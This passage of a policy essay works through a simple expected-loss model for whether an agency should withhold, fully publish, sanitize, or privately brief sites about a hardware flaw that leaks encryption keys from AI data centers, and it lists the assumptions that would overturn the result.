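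Suppose an agency discovers that a common accelerator leaks encryption keys, and it considers the next H years. The chance that a hostile service already knows about the leak is k. If the agency publishes everything, owners need T years to fix their sites, and a share m of the sites eventually get the fix. One unit of loss is the harm done in a year when every site is exposed to an attacker who knows about the leak.

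If the agency withholds the finding, nobody fixes anything, and the expected loss is:

withheld = k × H

If it publishes, the attacker is certain to know. Every site is exposed for T years, and after that only the sites without a fix are:

published = T + (1 − m) × (H − T)

If H = 10 years, T = 4 years and m = 0.9, publishing results in 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6 units of harm. Withholding results in 10 × k units, where k is the probability that the attacker already knows. The agency should therefore publish only if k is above 0.46.

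Four years is a plausible time to redesign a chip or rebuild a hall, but software can be updated much faster. In a study of military cyber weapons, RAND found that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. With T = 0.25, or three months, the loss from publishing is only about 1.2 units, and publishing is the better choice when k is above about 0.12. Much of the common advice to publish flaws comes from software and doesn't necessarily apply to hardware.

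Now add a sanitized rule that gives the protection but not the reason. Some owners won't pay for a measure that nobody explains, so assume that it fixes 70% of sites instead of 90%. Assume also that the rule has a 0.1 chance of tipping off an attacker who didn't know. If s is the share of sites fixed and q is the chance of a tip-off, the loss is:

sanitized = (k + (1 − k) × q) × (T + (1 − s) × (H − T))

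The first bracket is the chance that the attacker eventually knows, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 at k = 0.3. The second is the exposure, 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8. Their product is 2.1.

| Expected loss with T = 4 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Publish everything | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Publish a sanitized rule | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The sanitized rule does best at k = 0.3 because it fixes most sites and usually doesn't tip off an attacker who doesn't already know. At k = 0.9 the attacker almost certainly knows already, so hiding the reason protects very little, and publishing everything is better because it gets more sites fixed. With these numbers, withholding is best when k is below about 0.12, the sanitized rule is best between 0.12 and 0.77, and full publication is best above that.

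RAND's estimates can be used to approximate k, with some caution. If no attacker knows the leak at the start and 5.7% of those who don't yet know it find it each year, an attacker knows it for about 2.4 of the 10 years on average, which gives a k of 0.24. The 14-year figure implies a slower rate of about 3.6% a year and a k of 0.16. A sanitized rule does better than withholding at both values, but only slightly at 0.16 (1.4 units against 1.6 for withholding). For a major intelligence service with its own antenna laboratories, k could be much higher.

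### What would overturn the result

The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There is one attacker, and its chance of knowing stays the same unless the agency publishes something.
- Publishing everything makes the attack usable immediately.
- All sites are equally valuable, and a fix stops the attack completely.
- Without a public rule, no site gets a fix.
- The agency's own use of the leak has no value.

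Changing the first assumption favors disclosure. If three rival services each have an independent 0.3 chance of knowing, the chance that at least one knows is about 0.66. If any one of them could do the full harm, withholding would cause 6.6 units of expected harm, more than full publication would.

Some of the other assumptions favor disclosure too strongly. The table changes one number at a time from a baseline of k = 0.3 and T = 4, where the sanitized rule was the best choice.

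| What changes | Where the sanitized rule stops being best | Better choice beyond that point |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule tips off an attacker | Above about 0.31 | Withhold |
| Share of sites that follow the rule | Below about 32% | Withhold |
| Value of a year of the agency's own eavesdropping | Above about 0.2 units | Withhold |
| Share of the value at sites the agency can brief privately | Above about 47% | Brief those sites |

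The chance of a tip-off is the most worrying. Valsorda inferred a target from the NSA's wording in less than a day, so an estimated chance of 0.1 would be optimistic for a rule that singled out one narrow frequency band. That estimate is more reasonable for a flat limit across all frequencies.

The share of sites that follow the rule could also be low, because companies can leave PE-19 out of their plans and a shielding rule for AI data centers would probably be voluntary too. Full publication has the same weakness. If it led only half the sites to install a fix, the loss would be 7 units, and publication would be better than silence only if k exceeded 0.7.

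The figure for eavesdropping assumes that the agency uses the same leak against foreign data centers, and that their owners follow the public rule as quickly and as often as American ones do. The agency would then lose 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 years of collection. The sanitized rule saves about 0.85 units at home, so it isn't worth publishing if each lost year of collection is worth more than about 0.2 units. Only the agency can estimate this value, and it has an obvious interest in a high figure.

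Private briefings do surprisingly well. If the agency briefs sites that hold 90% of the value, and those sites fix the leak in four years without telling anyone, the loss at k = 0.3 is 0.3 × (4 + 0.1 × 6), or about 1.4 units. The claim that briefing a few sensitive sites is enough is therefore correct if those sites hold most of the value and can act on what they hear. This may be roughly true for the weights of a few leading models. It is less likely for encryption keys, which every operator has, or for research ideas that staff discuss in several offices. At k = 0.9, a briefing beats the sanitized rule only if the briefed sites hold more than about 69% of the value.

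An agency could also wait until owners have installed the fix and then publish everything. If nothing leaked during the four years, the loss would be 1.8 units at k = 0.3 and 4.2 at k = 0.9, less than under either full publication or the sanitized rule. But four years of secrecy is unrealistic, given that the Spectre and Meltdown embargo lasted only about seven months.

Outsiders can measure some of these numbers. Chipmakers know how long a redesign takes, and surveys could show how many companies follow a voluntary rule. Any estimates of the chance that a rival already has the same knowledge, and of the value of the agency's own eavesdropping, are in classified files. GAO's auditors would need both estimates to answer the letter's third question, about what more the government can release.
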